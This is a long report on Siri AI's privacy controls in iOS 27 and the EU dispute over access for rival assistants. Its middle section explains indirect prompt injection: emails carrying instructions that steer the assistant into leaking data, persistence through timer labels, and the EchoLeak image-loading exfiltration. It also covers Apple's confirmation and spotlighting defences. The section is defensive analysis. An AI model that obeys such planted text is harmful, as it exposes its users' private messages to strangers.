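Suppose the traveller with the hotel booking in Lisbon adds Apple's Mail app to the list. Siri AI can no longer find the confirmation number in the email or answer a question about the email when it is open on the screen. The phone should also stop offering to add invitations from Mail to the calendar, and a search from the Home Screen probably won't find the email. The traveller can still open Mail and look for it there.

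When Mail is excluded, Siri also can't draft an email there, because Apple says exclusion stops Siri from taking actions in an app. Kasiya is more cautious, writing that the setting "may affect" drafting in Mail or texting in WhatsApp. This may surprise people who only wanted to protect old correspondence. Writing a new email reveals nothing about existing ones, but the setting blocks both reading an app and acting in it.

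As a partial workaround, the traveller could ask Siri for a polite complaint about a noisy room and paste it into Mail. Siri would write it without access to the earlier emails, so it might be more generic, and the traveller would have to supply the dates and the hotel's name.

Excluding an app does not stop Siri AI from finding the same information in another app. If the hotel also texted the number, Siri AI could find it in Messages. It could also find the number in a screenshot in Photos or in the notes of a calendar entry. If the traveller reads the same mailbox in a second email app that works with Siri, they would have to exclude that app too.

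Some smaller details may also remain available. Apple says a device may send it "contextual data" when someone uses Siri, including the names of contacts, installed apps, and people labeled in Photos. A name alone can be revealing, for example if an app is for people recovering from addiction. Apple doesn't say whether excluding an app changes what the device may send.

### What happens to data already indexed

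By the time someone excludes Mail, the phone has usually indexed years of email. Apple does not say in its privacy notice whether the phone then deletes the index entries or keeps them and stops Siri and Search from using them.

Whether the phone keeps or deletes its index entries for an excluded app should make no difference to Siri's answers. It matters more if somebody else gets hold of the phone. Removing an app from the exclusion list takes a few taps, and Kasiya's steps don't include entering a passcode. If the phone has kept the entries, a jealous partner with the unlocked phone could remove Messages from the list and search it at once. If the phone has deleted them, it would first have to index the messages again, which took over a week for a whole phone in one early test.

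A user could get some idea of whether the phone keeps an excluded app's entries by excluding a large app, allowing it again the next day, and immediately searching for something old in it. An instant result would suggest that the phone had kept the entries. A failed search would be harder to interpret, since the phone might have kept them but need time to make them available again.

After a user excludes Mail, emails that Siri has already quoted in saved conversations may also remain there, and Apple doesn't explain whether Siri's memory can still use them.

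### Declining Siri AI or turning Siri off

The most complete protection against Siri AI is not to turn it on. Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*, written during the public beta, said that the phone asks about Siri AI after the update and that people who decline can turn it on later in Settings. On 2 December, Apple still described Siri AI as something users turn on. Those who don't will keep an older version, which Settings calls "Siri Classic". People who have already accepted can switch back to it, although EFF warned that they could do so only "for now".

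The choice also affects other devices. An Apple Watch uses the same version of Siri as its paired iPhone, according to Apple, and some Apple TV boxes can use the new features if they are paired with a device that has Siri AI turned on.

Apple says that if someone declines Siri AI, their Siri requests do not go to Private Cloud Compute, and the phone processes them itself "whenever possible". Otherwise, the requests go to Apple's ordinary servers, without the protections Apple built for Siri AI. Lumia Security found that dictated WhatsApp messages went to these ordinary servers. The older Siri can't search years of messages to answer a question, so declining makes good sense for someone who objects to that searching, but less sense for someone whose main worry is what they dictate. Siri's settings show whether the phone processes speech itself.

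Apple's February notice left unclear whether the company keeps transcripts of Siri AI requests by default. The October version also helps clarify this. It lists the text of what people say to Siri among the additional data Apple collects from those who opt in to an improvement programme, though searches remain an exception.

Declining Siri AI probably does not stop the phone from indexing its contents, because Apple rebuilt the index for ordinary search as well. Declining it also does not stop suggestions, which have their own switches.

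Users can disable Siri entirely by tapping Turn Off Siri in Settings > Siri. Dictation has a separate switch in the keyboard settings. Parents can block both through Screen Time, Apple's system of usage limits, under Content & Privacy Restrictions.

It is less certain whether people can turn off Apple Intelligence, the wider set of AI features. In June, Manual do Usuário's *Apple Intelligence may become mandatory in iOS and macOS 27* reported that the switch had disappeared from the first beta. Apple's December support page still mentions people who "have turned off Apple Intelligence", but it also covers older software, so this doesn't prove the switch came back.

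### Organisations and on-device processing

An employer may have stronger reasons than an individual to keep data on the phone. A law firm, for example, might let its staff search their email with Siri AI provided that no client correspondence reaches an outside server.

In June, Apple told administrators in *Apple Intelligence Management* that they could not limit its AI features to the device. Apple said they could turn off individual features and use their existing management tools to restrict particular apps. It also promised that later beta versions would include more controls for Siri AI and for Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about images.

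None of this would give the law firm what it wants. If the firm turns off a feature because it sometimes uses a server, staff also lose it for tasks the phone could have handled alone. This is especially a problem with Siri AI, because the software decides where to process each request.

Apple gave that answer three months before the release, but it probably still holds. Klosowski was asking for an on-device-only option on 28 October, two days after iOS 27.2 came out, so the update evidently did not give ordinary users one. Apple does not appear to have announced one for organisations by early December either. The controls it promised in June may let administrators turn off more of Siri AI, but that would not confine it to the phone.

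Apple's latest notice suggests that an on-device mode would require more than a new switch. According to Apple, Private Cloud Compute determines how to handle a request and can assign the work to the phone. So a request may reach a server even when the phone does the rest. In an on-device mode, the phone would have to make that decision and presumably refuse some requests.

Siri may send a user's question to a server even if the user has excluded the app that holds the answer. Someone who has excluded Mail and asks "What did the clinic say about my biopsy?" gets no answer from their email, but the question itself may still leave the phone.

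Users can check afterwards which requests left the device. The Apple Intelligence & PCC Report, under Settings > Privacy & Security, records requests sent to Private Cloud Compute and to outside chatbots, including those made on a paired watch. The user has to choose how long a period it covers, wait for requests to be made, and export a file. An administrator might use the report on a test phone to learn which tasks go to a server, but it can't block them.

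Outside chatbots are easier to control. Apple says that ChatGPT receives nothing from Siri until the user sets up the extension, and that a setting called Confirm Requests makes the phone prompt the user before it sends a question.

### Defaults, ease of use and single conversations

A privacy setting is most useful if it protects people who never open it, is easy for others to find, and lets them restrict only the access that concerns them. Apple's controls meet some of these criteria better than others.

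| Control | If the user does nothing | Where it is | Smallest thing it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI itself | Off | A question after the update, then Settings > Siri | The whole assistant |
| "Learn from this App" (before iOS 27.2) | On | Settings > Siri > App Access | Learning from one app |
| "Show Content in Search" (before iOS 27.2) | On | A separate switch for each app | Searches of one app |
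| Excluded Apps (from iOS 27.2) | Nothing excluded | Settings > Siri | One app |

Nobody gets Siri AI without accepting it, which is a good default and the most important one. Once someone accepts, the other defaults favour access. Excluded Apps is a list of exceptions, so a banking or therapy app that someone installs next year will be open to Siri AI if its developer takes part, unless the owner remembers to add it to the list.

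Gemini, Google's assistant on Android phones, instead connects only to the apps that users pick. EFF preferred this approach, although it found the process less intuitive than Apple's. But according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2*, Gemini can also read notifications and the screen, and users can't turn off either ability for individual apps. To keep Gemini from reading Signal notifications, they have to turn off a setting that it also needs for basic tasks such as timers. Apple now offers better control over what the assistant can read on the screen, although Google's default for connected apps is better.

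Excluded Apps is much easier to find and understand than the settings it replaced, because it has a plain name and is two taps into Settings. The strongest evidence that the earlier settings were confusing is that a journalist who covers Apple's products pointed readers to what was probably the wrong switch. Still, most people never look through their settings. More than a month after the update, *The underrated iOS setting that lets you exclude apps from Siri* (Evans, 2026) introduced the list to Engadget's readers as something they needed to know about. The article is weak evidence of how many people use the list, but Apple has apparently published no usage figures.

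The controls do worst on single conversations. Evans's article recommends the list to people who want to keep Siri away from "sensitive work emails or surprise party plans", but the list can only exclude whole apps. Someone planning a party in a group chat has to exclude all of Messages, and then can't ask Siri to read out a text from the babysitter while driving. Someone with work and personal accounts in Mail has to exclude both to keep Siri away from the work emails.

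A developer raised the same problem with Apple in June, asking in the thread *Spotlight semantic index & entity schemas* how to keep particular sensitive items, or single fields within an item, out of Siri's reach. The thread shows no reply. Developers can decide what their own apps add to the index, so a messaging company could build its own switch for each chat. Apple would have to build one for Messages.

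For now, people can separate sensitive material by app. They can read work email in one app and personal email in another, and exclude only the work app. They can also move a private conversation to an excluded app such as Signal, if the other people in it are willing to move too.

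## Whether hostile text can make Siri misuse its access

Anyone who knows an iPhone owner's email address can send an email that Siri AI may later read. The phone indexes the email soon after it arrives. Weeks later, when the owner asks a question, Siri may pass that email to a language model along with the owner's private messages. Security researchers worry that Siri might follow instructions written in the email.

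Private processing would not stop Siri from following instructions in a stranger's email, even if Apple's servers worked exactly as promised. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained why in *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), published on the blog Cryptography Engineering the day after Apple announced Siri AI. Green thought Apple's arrangement with Google was probably good enough to keep both companies out of people's data. But Green compared an assistant that only reads private files to a human assistant in a windowless room with no telephone, where the files are safe but the assistant can do very little. Once the assistant can look things up and contact people, Green wrote, privacy depends on "your assistant's discretion and judgement".

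### How an email becomes a command

Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. An attacker puts instructions into something an AI model will read, such as an email, a web page or a calendar invitation, hoping the model will treat them as its user's wishes. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never addresses the assistant, which reads the text while handling the user's own request.

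Older software separates commands from content. If an email contains the words "delete all my photos", a mail program only displays them. A language model receives Apple's standing instructions, the user's question and the email as one stream of text, so text in the email may function as a command, as Scientific American explained. The model has to infer from the wording and context whose wishes each passage expresses, and an attacker can word the email to mislead it.

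Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction in an email, because people sometimes want it to follow those instructions. Someone might ask Siri to do whatever the landlord's email says about the meter reading. Filtering out hidden text isn't enough either. In September, *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) described an email that misled an AI summariser with text any reader could see.

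Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a June session for app developers, divides the possible effects of hostile text into two kinds. With "data poisoning", the assistant does what the user asked but with a detail changed, such as sending the attacker a message meant for the user's mother. With "action poisoning", it does something else. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the assistant opens a malicious web page that receives the email's contents.

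The engineers also showed how a harmless-looking action can let an attack persist. Setting a timer does little damage, but a timer can have a label, which the model writes. If an attacker's text ends up in the label, the assistant will read it again when the user asks which timers are running, a request that may have nothing to do with the email that carried the attack.

### Willison's three conditions

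Simon Willison, the programmer who had praised Private Cloud Compute in 2024, also devised the best-known test for whether an assistant is vulnerable to such text. He calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send information out. If an assistant has all three, a stranger's text can direct it to find private data and send it to the stranger, but removing any one prevents that kind of theft.

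When Apple postponed the personalised version of Siri in March 2025, Willison suggested in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* that security might be the reason, because the planned features were the "worst possible combination" for prompt injection. This was a hunch, as Apple had said only that the work was taking longer than it expected.

Siri AI meets the first condition, since searching private data is its main selling point. It also meets the second, because strangers can write emails and texts, send calendar invitations, and publish the web pages that Siri reads from the screen. The orchestrator gives some protection by passing on only the items that best match a request, so a hostile email does nothing until a search selects it. But a hostile email about an ordinary subject could well match an ordinary request.

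The third condition takes more working out, because information could leave by several routes and Apple restricts some of them more than others.

| Route | Who could receive the information | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A message or email | The person at the address | Siri may ask first, and the user may read the draft |
| A shared album, or a calendar event with guests | The other members or guests | Siri may ask first |
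| An action in another company's app | The app and possibly its developer | Apple says Siri passes on only what the request calls for |
| A web search | Apple, and other search tools for a random sample | Searches go through Apple's own service |
| A question to ChatGPT | OpenAI | The user has to set up the extension, and can require a prompt each time |
| Opening a web address | Whoever runs the site | In a June test version, Siri refused to read pasted links |

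An attacker would gain little by getting Siri to put private data in a web search, because the query goes to Apple. A commenter on Green's post wrote that Siri's models cannot reach the open internet and that web answers come from an index Apple maintains. The commenter had not kept the sources, but the claim fits Apple's description of its web knowledge service. Green was worried instead that an assistant might put more private facts into a query than the search needs, even with no attacker involved.

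Messages, email and app actions are enough to meet the third condition, though a watchful user can often stop them. Justin Titi's keynote demonstration with the garden shed met all three conditions: it involved family messages, suppliers' documents and an email to one of those suppliers. If that supplier had been dishonest and put hostile text in its documents, it would also have received the email, although Titi could still have read the draft before sending it.

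Natalie Shapira, a security researcher at Northeastern University who studies AI agents, told Scientific American that the difficulty is "the chain of permissions and actions" connecting a model to many apps and services. Each step in the shed demonstration was reasonable by itself. A person might let an assistant read business documents, search family messages and write to suppliers without considering what a supplier could do with those permissions combined.

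App developers have the same difficulty. NowSecure's *What AppSec teams need to know about App Intents* (2026) points out that an app still decides which actions it offers to Siri, but no longer controls when Siri selects them as part of a longer task. A developer can test an action thoroughly inside one app and still not know what text Siri will have read just before using it. NowSecure sells app security testing, so it has an interest in stressing the risk, but Apple's own session describes the same arrangement.

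### EchoLeak

The best-documented example in a comparable product is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. According to Scientific American, an attacker only had to send one email, and the recipient did not have to click on anything. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something unrelated, it followed the instructions in the email and exposed private data it could read.

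The software leaked the data by automatically loading an image, with no on-screen warning. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it.

EchoLeak shows that the third condition can hold without an obvious "send" button. Loading a picture looks like part of displaying an answer, so a designer listing risky actions may overlook it. This does not prove that Siri AI has the same weakness, since the two products handle images and links differently, but anyone testing Siri AI would need to look for indirect routes like this as well as those in the table.

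### What Apple does about it

Apple accepts Willison's analysis, but its engineers widened the third condition from sending information out to any action with side effects, because an attacker might want to delete photos or spend money. They told developers that solving indirect prompt injection "is an active research area", so the best approach for now is to understand the risk and reduce it.

Apple distinguishes between deterministic and probabilistic defences. A deterministic defence is a fixed rule in ordinary code, which works the same way whatever text the model has processed. A probabilistic defence makes the model less likely to follow instructions in hostile text, but it can fail. Apple advises developers to build on deterministic defences, and says it used some of the techniques from the session in Siri AI.

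Confirmation is the most important deterministic safeguard. After the model chooses an action, separate software estimates the risk before the action runs, even if a hostile email misled the model into choosing it. The estimate is based on the current state of the system and what the action can do, such as deleting things, sending data out or changing shared content. If the risk is high, the phone asks the user, and the action runs only if the user agrees.

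The estimate could be wrong. NowSecure writes that higher-risk actions trigger a confirmation, but Apple's engineers promised only that the system is "more likely" to ask. Apple has a good reason not to ask every time, since people soon stop reading prompts that appear constantly. Prompts also work better against some attacks than others. Most people would notice a stranger's name in place of their mother's, but fewer would spot one private sentence in a long email they had expected Siri to write.

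Apple's main probabilistic defence is "spotlighting", marking text from outside sources as untrusted for the model. Apple warned developers that an attacker could word an injection to cancel the marking, but still recommended using it because some models follow it more reliably than others.

In another June session, Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), the engineer who answered the question said Apple combines confirmations with spotlighting, and called spotlighting probabilistic. Apple's published summary of the session sounds firmer, stating that Apple treats untrusted content "as data, not instructions". Apple does try to separate the two, but the engineer did not guarantee that the model will respect the separation.

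The same panel described two limits on where personal data can go. The process that gathers data for Siri runs in a part of the system that other processes can't use, and Siri gives a third-party app only the data the user's request requires. These measures should stop an app from collecting extra information. They are less effective against an injection that changes what the request appears to be.

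Apple also suggests removing sensitive details before a model receives them. This is the surest protection, because a model can't leak what it never received. But it suits the tea-ordering app in Apple's session better than it suits Siri, which needs names, addresses and booking numbers to answer the questions people ask it. The closest an owner can get is to exclude an app such as Mail, which keeps both private correspondence and strangers' emails away from Siri.

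### Pasted links and locked phones

Siri cannot fetch a web page when someone pastes its address and asks for a summary, which closes off one of the attacks that Apple's engineers described. KNTS reported in *Apple is making Siri AI say no more clearly* that the second test version of iOS 27 instructed Siri to refuse such requests plainly and stop suggesting workarounds. Siri was already unable to fetch the pages before this change.

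Apple gave no reason for the change, which may have been about accuracy or publishers' rights rather than security. The inability to fetch the page protects users more than the instruction does, because an instruction is only more text to a model, which may follow other text instead. The limit also leaves a large gap, because a hostile page can reach a model without anyone pasting a link. Safari could still summarise a page the user had open, and Siri can read what is on the screen. Apple may have changed the behaviour again before the release.

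Another defence limits what a thief can do with Siri from the lock screen. According to Apple, an action that fits one of its predefined schemas gets a default rule suited to its sensitivity, which the developer can make stricter but not weaker. For custom actions, developers have to set the rule themselves. NowSecure's *iOS 27 security* (2026) warned that anyone could trigger app actions from the lock screen, including payments, unless the developer explicitly required the owner to unlock the phone first. That warning applies to custom actions, but it overstates the danger for actions that fit Apple's schemas.

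### How often such defences fail

The one useful measurement of an Apple model's resistance to hostile text predates Siri AI. In April 2026, 9to5Mac reported that researchers had attacked the on-device model in an earlier version of Apple Intelligence. They inserted their attack into 100 randomly assembled prompts, using Wikipedia paragraphs as the innocent text, and it worked in 76. The researchers had told Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

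Because the prompts were chosen at random, the result is more convincing than a single successful demonstration, although with 100 trials the true rate could be about eight percentage points higher or lower. The result measures how often the researchers could misdirect a model, which is only one step towards stealing someone's email, and it applies to the system before Apple's fix. A success rate for the strengthened version would be more useful, but Apple has apparently not published one for that version or for Siri AI.

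heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* adds a detail that is awkward for Apple. The attacks took advantage of the fact that Apple tries a weaker model on the device before it turns to a more capable one on a server. For privacy, the phone is the better place to process an email. For resisting a trick in that email, the server's model may be better. Apple has since replaced its models, so the difference may have narrowed, but an iPhone 15 Pro still has to rely on a much smaller model than Apple's servers do.

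Even a low failure rate can be too high, because attackers can keep trying. If a defence stopped 99 out of every 100 attempts, and each attempt was independent, someone who sent 100 hostile emails would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure might do better. This is why Apple tells developers to treat fixed rules as the baseline and spotlighting as an extra.

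Other companies have not solved the problem either. In June, *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the security firm SafeBreach had found an attack that could take over Google's Gemini on Android phones through message notifications. Gemini is a closer comparison for Siri AI than Copilot is, because it too is a phone assistant that reads messages from anyone who has the owner's number.

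In the same month, as Cryptography Engineering noted, OpenAI introduced a "lockdown mode" that stops ChatGPT from searching the web, because a search might leak a user's sensitive documents. The mode takes away a useful feature to remove one of Willison's conditions, instead of relying on the model to resist hostile text. This strongly suggests that OpenAI's engineers had limited trust in the model.

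### What has come to light since the release

In June, Scientific American wrote that no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in public use. As of early December, nobody appears to have published a security test of the released version, and there is no known case of hostile text causing Siri AI to leak someone's data. The published trials tested usefulness. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that David Pogue tried 125 requests in the week of the release to see what the assistant could do. Even if it had handled all of them, it could still follow instructions hidden in a stranger's email.

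Apple's security updates reveal little about this risk. iOS 27 fixed 126 flaws, 20 of them in the kernel, the core of the operating system (Ofonagoro, 2026, *iOS 27 Fixes 126 Security Flaws, Including 20 Kernel Issues*). In October, the 27.2 updates for iPhones and Macs fixed another 286 (Kovacs, 2026, *iOS, macOS 27.2 Patch 286 Bugs*). These totals cover everything from graphics to networking. Prompt injection also exploits how a model processes text rather than a particular mistake in the code. Apple might make Siri more resistant to it by retraining a model or adding a confirmation step, and neither change would necessarily appear in a list of fixes.

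MacRumors' *Here's What Apple Fixed in iOS 27.2.1 and macOS 27.2.1* (2026) describes an iMessage flaw, fixed on 9 November, that could have let a remote attacker join a group chat and receive its messages. This was an ordinary software fault unrelated to Siri, but it bears on the value of confirmations, because someone who approves a message to the family group is relying on the group containing only family.

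In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found fraudulent emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people reading them. The emails show that attackers intend to manipulate assistants, but not that they have succeeded against Siri AI. Some of these frauds would work without Willison's third condition. If an assistant describes a fake bank email as genuine, the user may hand over the password themselves, and no confirmation appears because the assistant has taken no action.

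The lack of a published attack on Siri AI is only mildly reassuring. The assistant had been out for less than three months, and only some iPhone owners could use it. Researchers also tend to keep a flaw quiet until the company has fixed it. The news reports about Apple's older model came about six months after researchers warned the company, so a flaw found in Siri AI on its release day might not become public until March 2027.

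## Whether rival assistants in the EU must get the same access

Apple says Siri AI can safely search people's messages and act inside their apps, but that the same access would be dangerous if EU law required Apple to give it to other companies' assistants. It has kept Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU for that reason. The dispute, usually described as one about competition, also tests Apple's privacy argument, because some of the dangers Apple describes would come with any assistant, while others depend on who runs it.

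### What the law requires

The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists four Apple products that the law covers: the App Store, the Safari browser, and the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad. Under Article 6(7), Apple must let other companies use, free of charge, the same features of those operating systems that its own services use. Companies that break the law face fines of up to 10 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

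The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the law. It says that if Apple releases Siri AI in the EU, it must give other developers access to equivalent features, "subject to user consent". An iPhone owner in the EU who preferred another assistant could then install it and let it search the same messages as Siri AI. People can already use ChatGPT through Siri, but ChatGPT receives only what Siri passes on.

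Article 6(7) has an exception that lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its operating system or virtual assistant, if it can justify them. The Commission has read this narrowly. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) quotes an earlier decision about opening the iPhone to other companies' devices, such as watches and headphones. In it, the Commission wrote that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as possible justifications and had settled on integrity alone. It added that Apple could not restrict other companies merely because they "are not the gatekeeper, and therefore cannot be trusted".

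### Apple's account

Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), published the day Apple announced Siri AI, said that regulators had accepted none of its proposals over several months. According to Apple, the regulators interpret the law as requiring it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device". An assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app, without the user continuing to see and control what it did. Apple pointed out that researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

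Apple said it had designed an alternative, the Trusted System Agent, which would act as an intermediary between other companies' assistants and the phone. Apple proposed to release Siri AI in the EU and introduce the agent gradually over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

Apple has published little about how the intermediary would work. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reported that the proposal would have protected privacy by limiting the data assistants could reach. If someone asked a rival assistant for a hotel confirmation number, for example, the intermediary might search the phone and share only the number, so that the other company never received the email. But Apple's software would still select the relevant data, so a rival could not search any better than Apple did.

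Apple also describes regulators as wanting more than the Commission's published position calls for. Siri AI can act only in apps whose developers take part, so equivalent access would not let a rival act in "any app". Regulators may have asked for more in private, but Apple did not quote them.

### The Commission's reply

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded the next day that withholding Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only" decision, because nothing in the law stops the company from introducing new products (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent "would have an equal chance to be chosen by iPhone users". He compared the request to a driver asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit.

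According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Commission spokesperson Regnier said that Apple had failed to develop a way to open the system while meeting the EU's own privacy and security standards. The Commission adds on its questions-and-answers page that Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply with the law.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Apple could have presented an idea and a timetable, and the Commission could have rejected the timetable without seeing a design detailed enough to judge. Regnier is right that Apple may release Siri AI whenever it likes. But Apple would have to open the same features to rivals from the first day, so it can also fairly say that the law affected its decision.

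### The terms the Commission set for Android

On 16 July, five weeks after this exchange, the Commission decided what Google must do for rival assistants on Android phones. The decision does not bind Apple, but it is the best guide to what the Commission might accept on the iPhone. It also sets out the rivals' case more fully than any other official document.

Google's Gemini can read what is on the screen, draw on data from other apps and carry out tasks in them. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, assistants that users install themselves can do almost none of this, so they can't compete however good their models are. In the Commission's example, a phone owner's partner sends a message asking about a flight number, and the phone shows the owner the number from an email. This resembles Magic Cue, which Tom Pritchard found creepy. The decision will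 let other companies offer such features too.

Google must open 11 features, and users will decide which assistants may use each one. An assistant will get stored data only if both the app and the user have chosen to share it with AI assistants. A messaging company could therefore withhold its chats from all AI assistants.

The decision also allows a safeguard that was missing from the Commission's April draft. Google may restrict five sensitive features, including access to stored app data and control of other apps through the screen, to assistants that meet standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google and independent bodies will certify these assistants. If Google has consistent evidence of practices that could cause severe and immediate harm, it may also suspend a certified assistant.

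The July decision weakens Apple's claim that the law would open the phone "without the essential protections", because it shows that the Commission will accept checks on who gets sensitive access. When Apple made that claim in June, the draft for Android and the earlier decision about watches and headphones gave it some support.

Wolters Kluwer objects that under this safeguard Google will help certify its own competitors, using criteria that regulators can't easily test, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". A gatekeeper could set the standard so high that almost no rival passed. If Apple got the same power, it might require every rival to process messages on servers like its own Private Cloud Compute. That would protect users, but it would be expensive, and the Commission would have to decide whether the requirement was necessary or just a way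 to exclude smaller companies.

Apple can also complain about the timing. Google has until August 2027 to open most of the features to rivals, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. Gemini keeps its privileged access in the meantime. The Commission had refused Siri AI a similar head start. The cases differ because Google's features were already on the market and Google now has binding deadlines, whereas Apple wanted permission to launch first. But for someone choosing an assistant in early 2027, the effect on competition would be much the same.

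### Why Europeans can use Siri AI on a Mac

Apple made Siri AI available in the EU on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not on the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone that has it. Developers in the EU can't test their iPhone apps with Siri AI, so a messaging company in Berlin can't check on its own phones what the assistant takes from its app. Scientific American reported in June that the new features were awaiting regulatory approval in China.

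Apple's statement doesn't explain why the Mac is different. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) gives the obvious reason, which is that the Digital Markets Act does not treat the Mac and Vision Pro systems as gatekeepers. Apple can release Siri AI on them without opening the same features to anyone else.

Apple objects to sharing the access with rival assistants, and never said that Siri AI itself was unsafe for Europeans. The difference between the Mac and the iPhone is therefore consistent with Apple's position, even though a Mac that syncs its owner's messages may let Siri AI search the same conversations that it can't search on the owner's iPhone.

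But the Mac can also help test Apple's prediction of harm. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that other companies' assistants already run on the Mac, which restricts software much less than the iPhone. A Mac owner can give a program access to the whole disk, including stored mail and messages. These assistants carry real risks, but Apple leaves the choice to the user.

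Apple could reply that the comparison is unfair. Far more people own phones than computers, they carry them everywhere, and many bought an iPhone because it restricts what apps can do. Those are good reasons for stricter checks on the iPhone, but weaker reasons for refusing access that Apple tolerates on its own computers.

### Which risks depend on the company

| Risk | With Siri AI | With another company's assistant |
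|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email misleads the assistant | Exists | Exists, and may be greater or smaller |
| Someone else uses the unlocked phone to search | Exists | Much the same |
| The assistant puts a private detail in a message | Exists | Exists, and depends on the model and the checks |
| A server keeps text from messages | Apple says its AI servers can't | Depends on the company's servers and policy |
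| The company uses private text for advertising or training | Apple asks before using Siri recordings for training and denies using Siri data for advertising | Depends on the company, its terms and EU data-protection law |
| The assistant is a fraud | Would require Apple to deceive its customers | Possible unless someone checks it first |

The hijackings that Apple cited belong in the first row because hostile text can mislead any assistant built on a language model. A rival with a more capable model might resist such text better than Siri AI does on an older iPhone. Without a published security test of Siri AI, there is no good evidence that it is safer against hostile text than its competitors.

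Apple could also limit what a rival assistant can do if it is misled. The iPhone could presumably ask the user to confirm risky actions by any company's assistant, as it does for Siri. The Android decision forbids "additional user friction" for rivals, but a prompt that Siri also had to show would not be additional.

Apple's argument is much stronger for reading a user's data than for acting on the user's behalf. A user can stop a payment by refusing to confirm it, but can't retrieve an email once it is on another company's server. The user then depends on that company to delete the text, keep its staff from reading it and not use it for anything else. Apple spent years building servers meant to make such trust unnecessary, and the Digital Markets Act doesn't require a rival to build anything similar. EU data-protection law would still apply, but it mostly punishes companies after something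 has gone wrong.

Consent solves only part of this. The phone's owner can decide which company to trust, and according to Pixel Envy, the Commission thinks that choice should be the owner's. People who write to the owner get no more say than they do with Siri AI, but an open system could send their messages to any company the owner picked, including one that kept them. Each additional assistant allowed to read messages would add another company that could lose or misuse them.

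This is a good argument for strict conditions on reading stored messages. It doesn't justify giving access only to Apple, since another company could build servers that keep nothing and that outsiders can inspect. Any company that kept everything could be refused access under the same conditions.

### Motives, and the talks since June

Apple also has commercial reasons to resist. An equally capable rival would make Siri less valuable, and Apple had opposed the Digital Markets Act long before it announced Siri AI. In September 2025, it asked the EU to repeal the law or, failing that, to have an independent agency enforce it and involve the EU's data-protection and cybersecurity agencies (Apple, 2025). That last request deserves attention whatever Apple's motives, because those agencies could help judge which conditions on rival assistants were necessary.

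In October, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman interpreted the delay as an attempt to pressure the Commission, according to *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026). Pixel Envy had earlier quoted a report in which Apple said that none of its engineers were working on opening Siri AI to competitors. If so, Apple had stopped work on the safeguard it said Europeans needed. That fits Gurman's interpretation, but it also fits Apple's complaint that it didn't know what regulators would accept.

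mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) argued that Apple could have launched the assistant in the EU without certain extras. A version that answered questions from the web but couldn't search messages would have given rivals much less private data to ask for. It would also have lacked the feature that Apple most wanted to sell.

The tone has since improved. Apple's chief executive at the time, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In June, Federighi had accused regulators of refusing to engage constructively. By 13 October, Apple was stating in a footnote to its product announcements that it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward, though it didn't say what had changed (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*).

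On 2 November, mobiFlip relayed a journalist's account from an Apple event that the outlook was more optimistic than the footnote suggested, and guessed that Siri AI would reach EU iPhones in spring 2027. Gurman's best case, a delay of about five months from early October, would put the launch at roughly the same time. Neither estimate is a commitment from Apple, which appears to have announced no date by early December.
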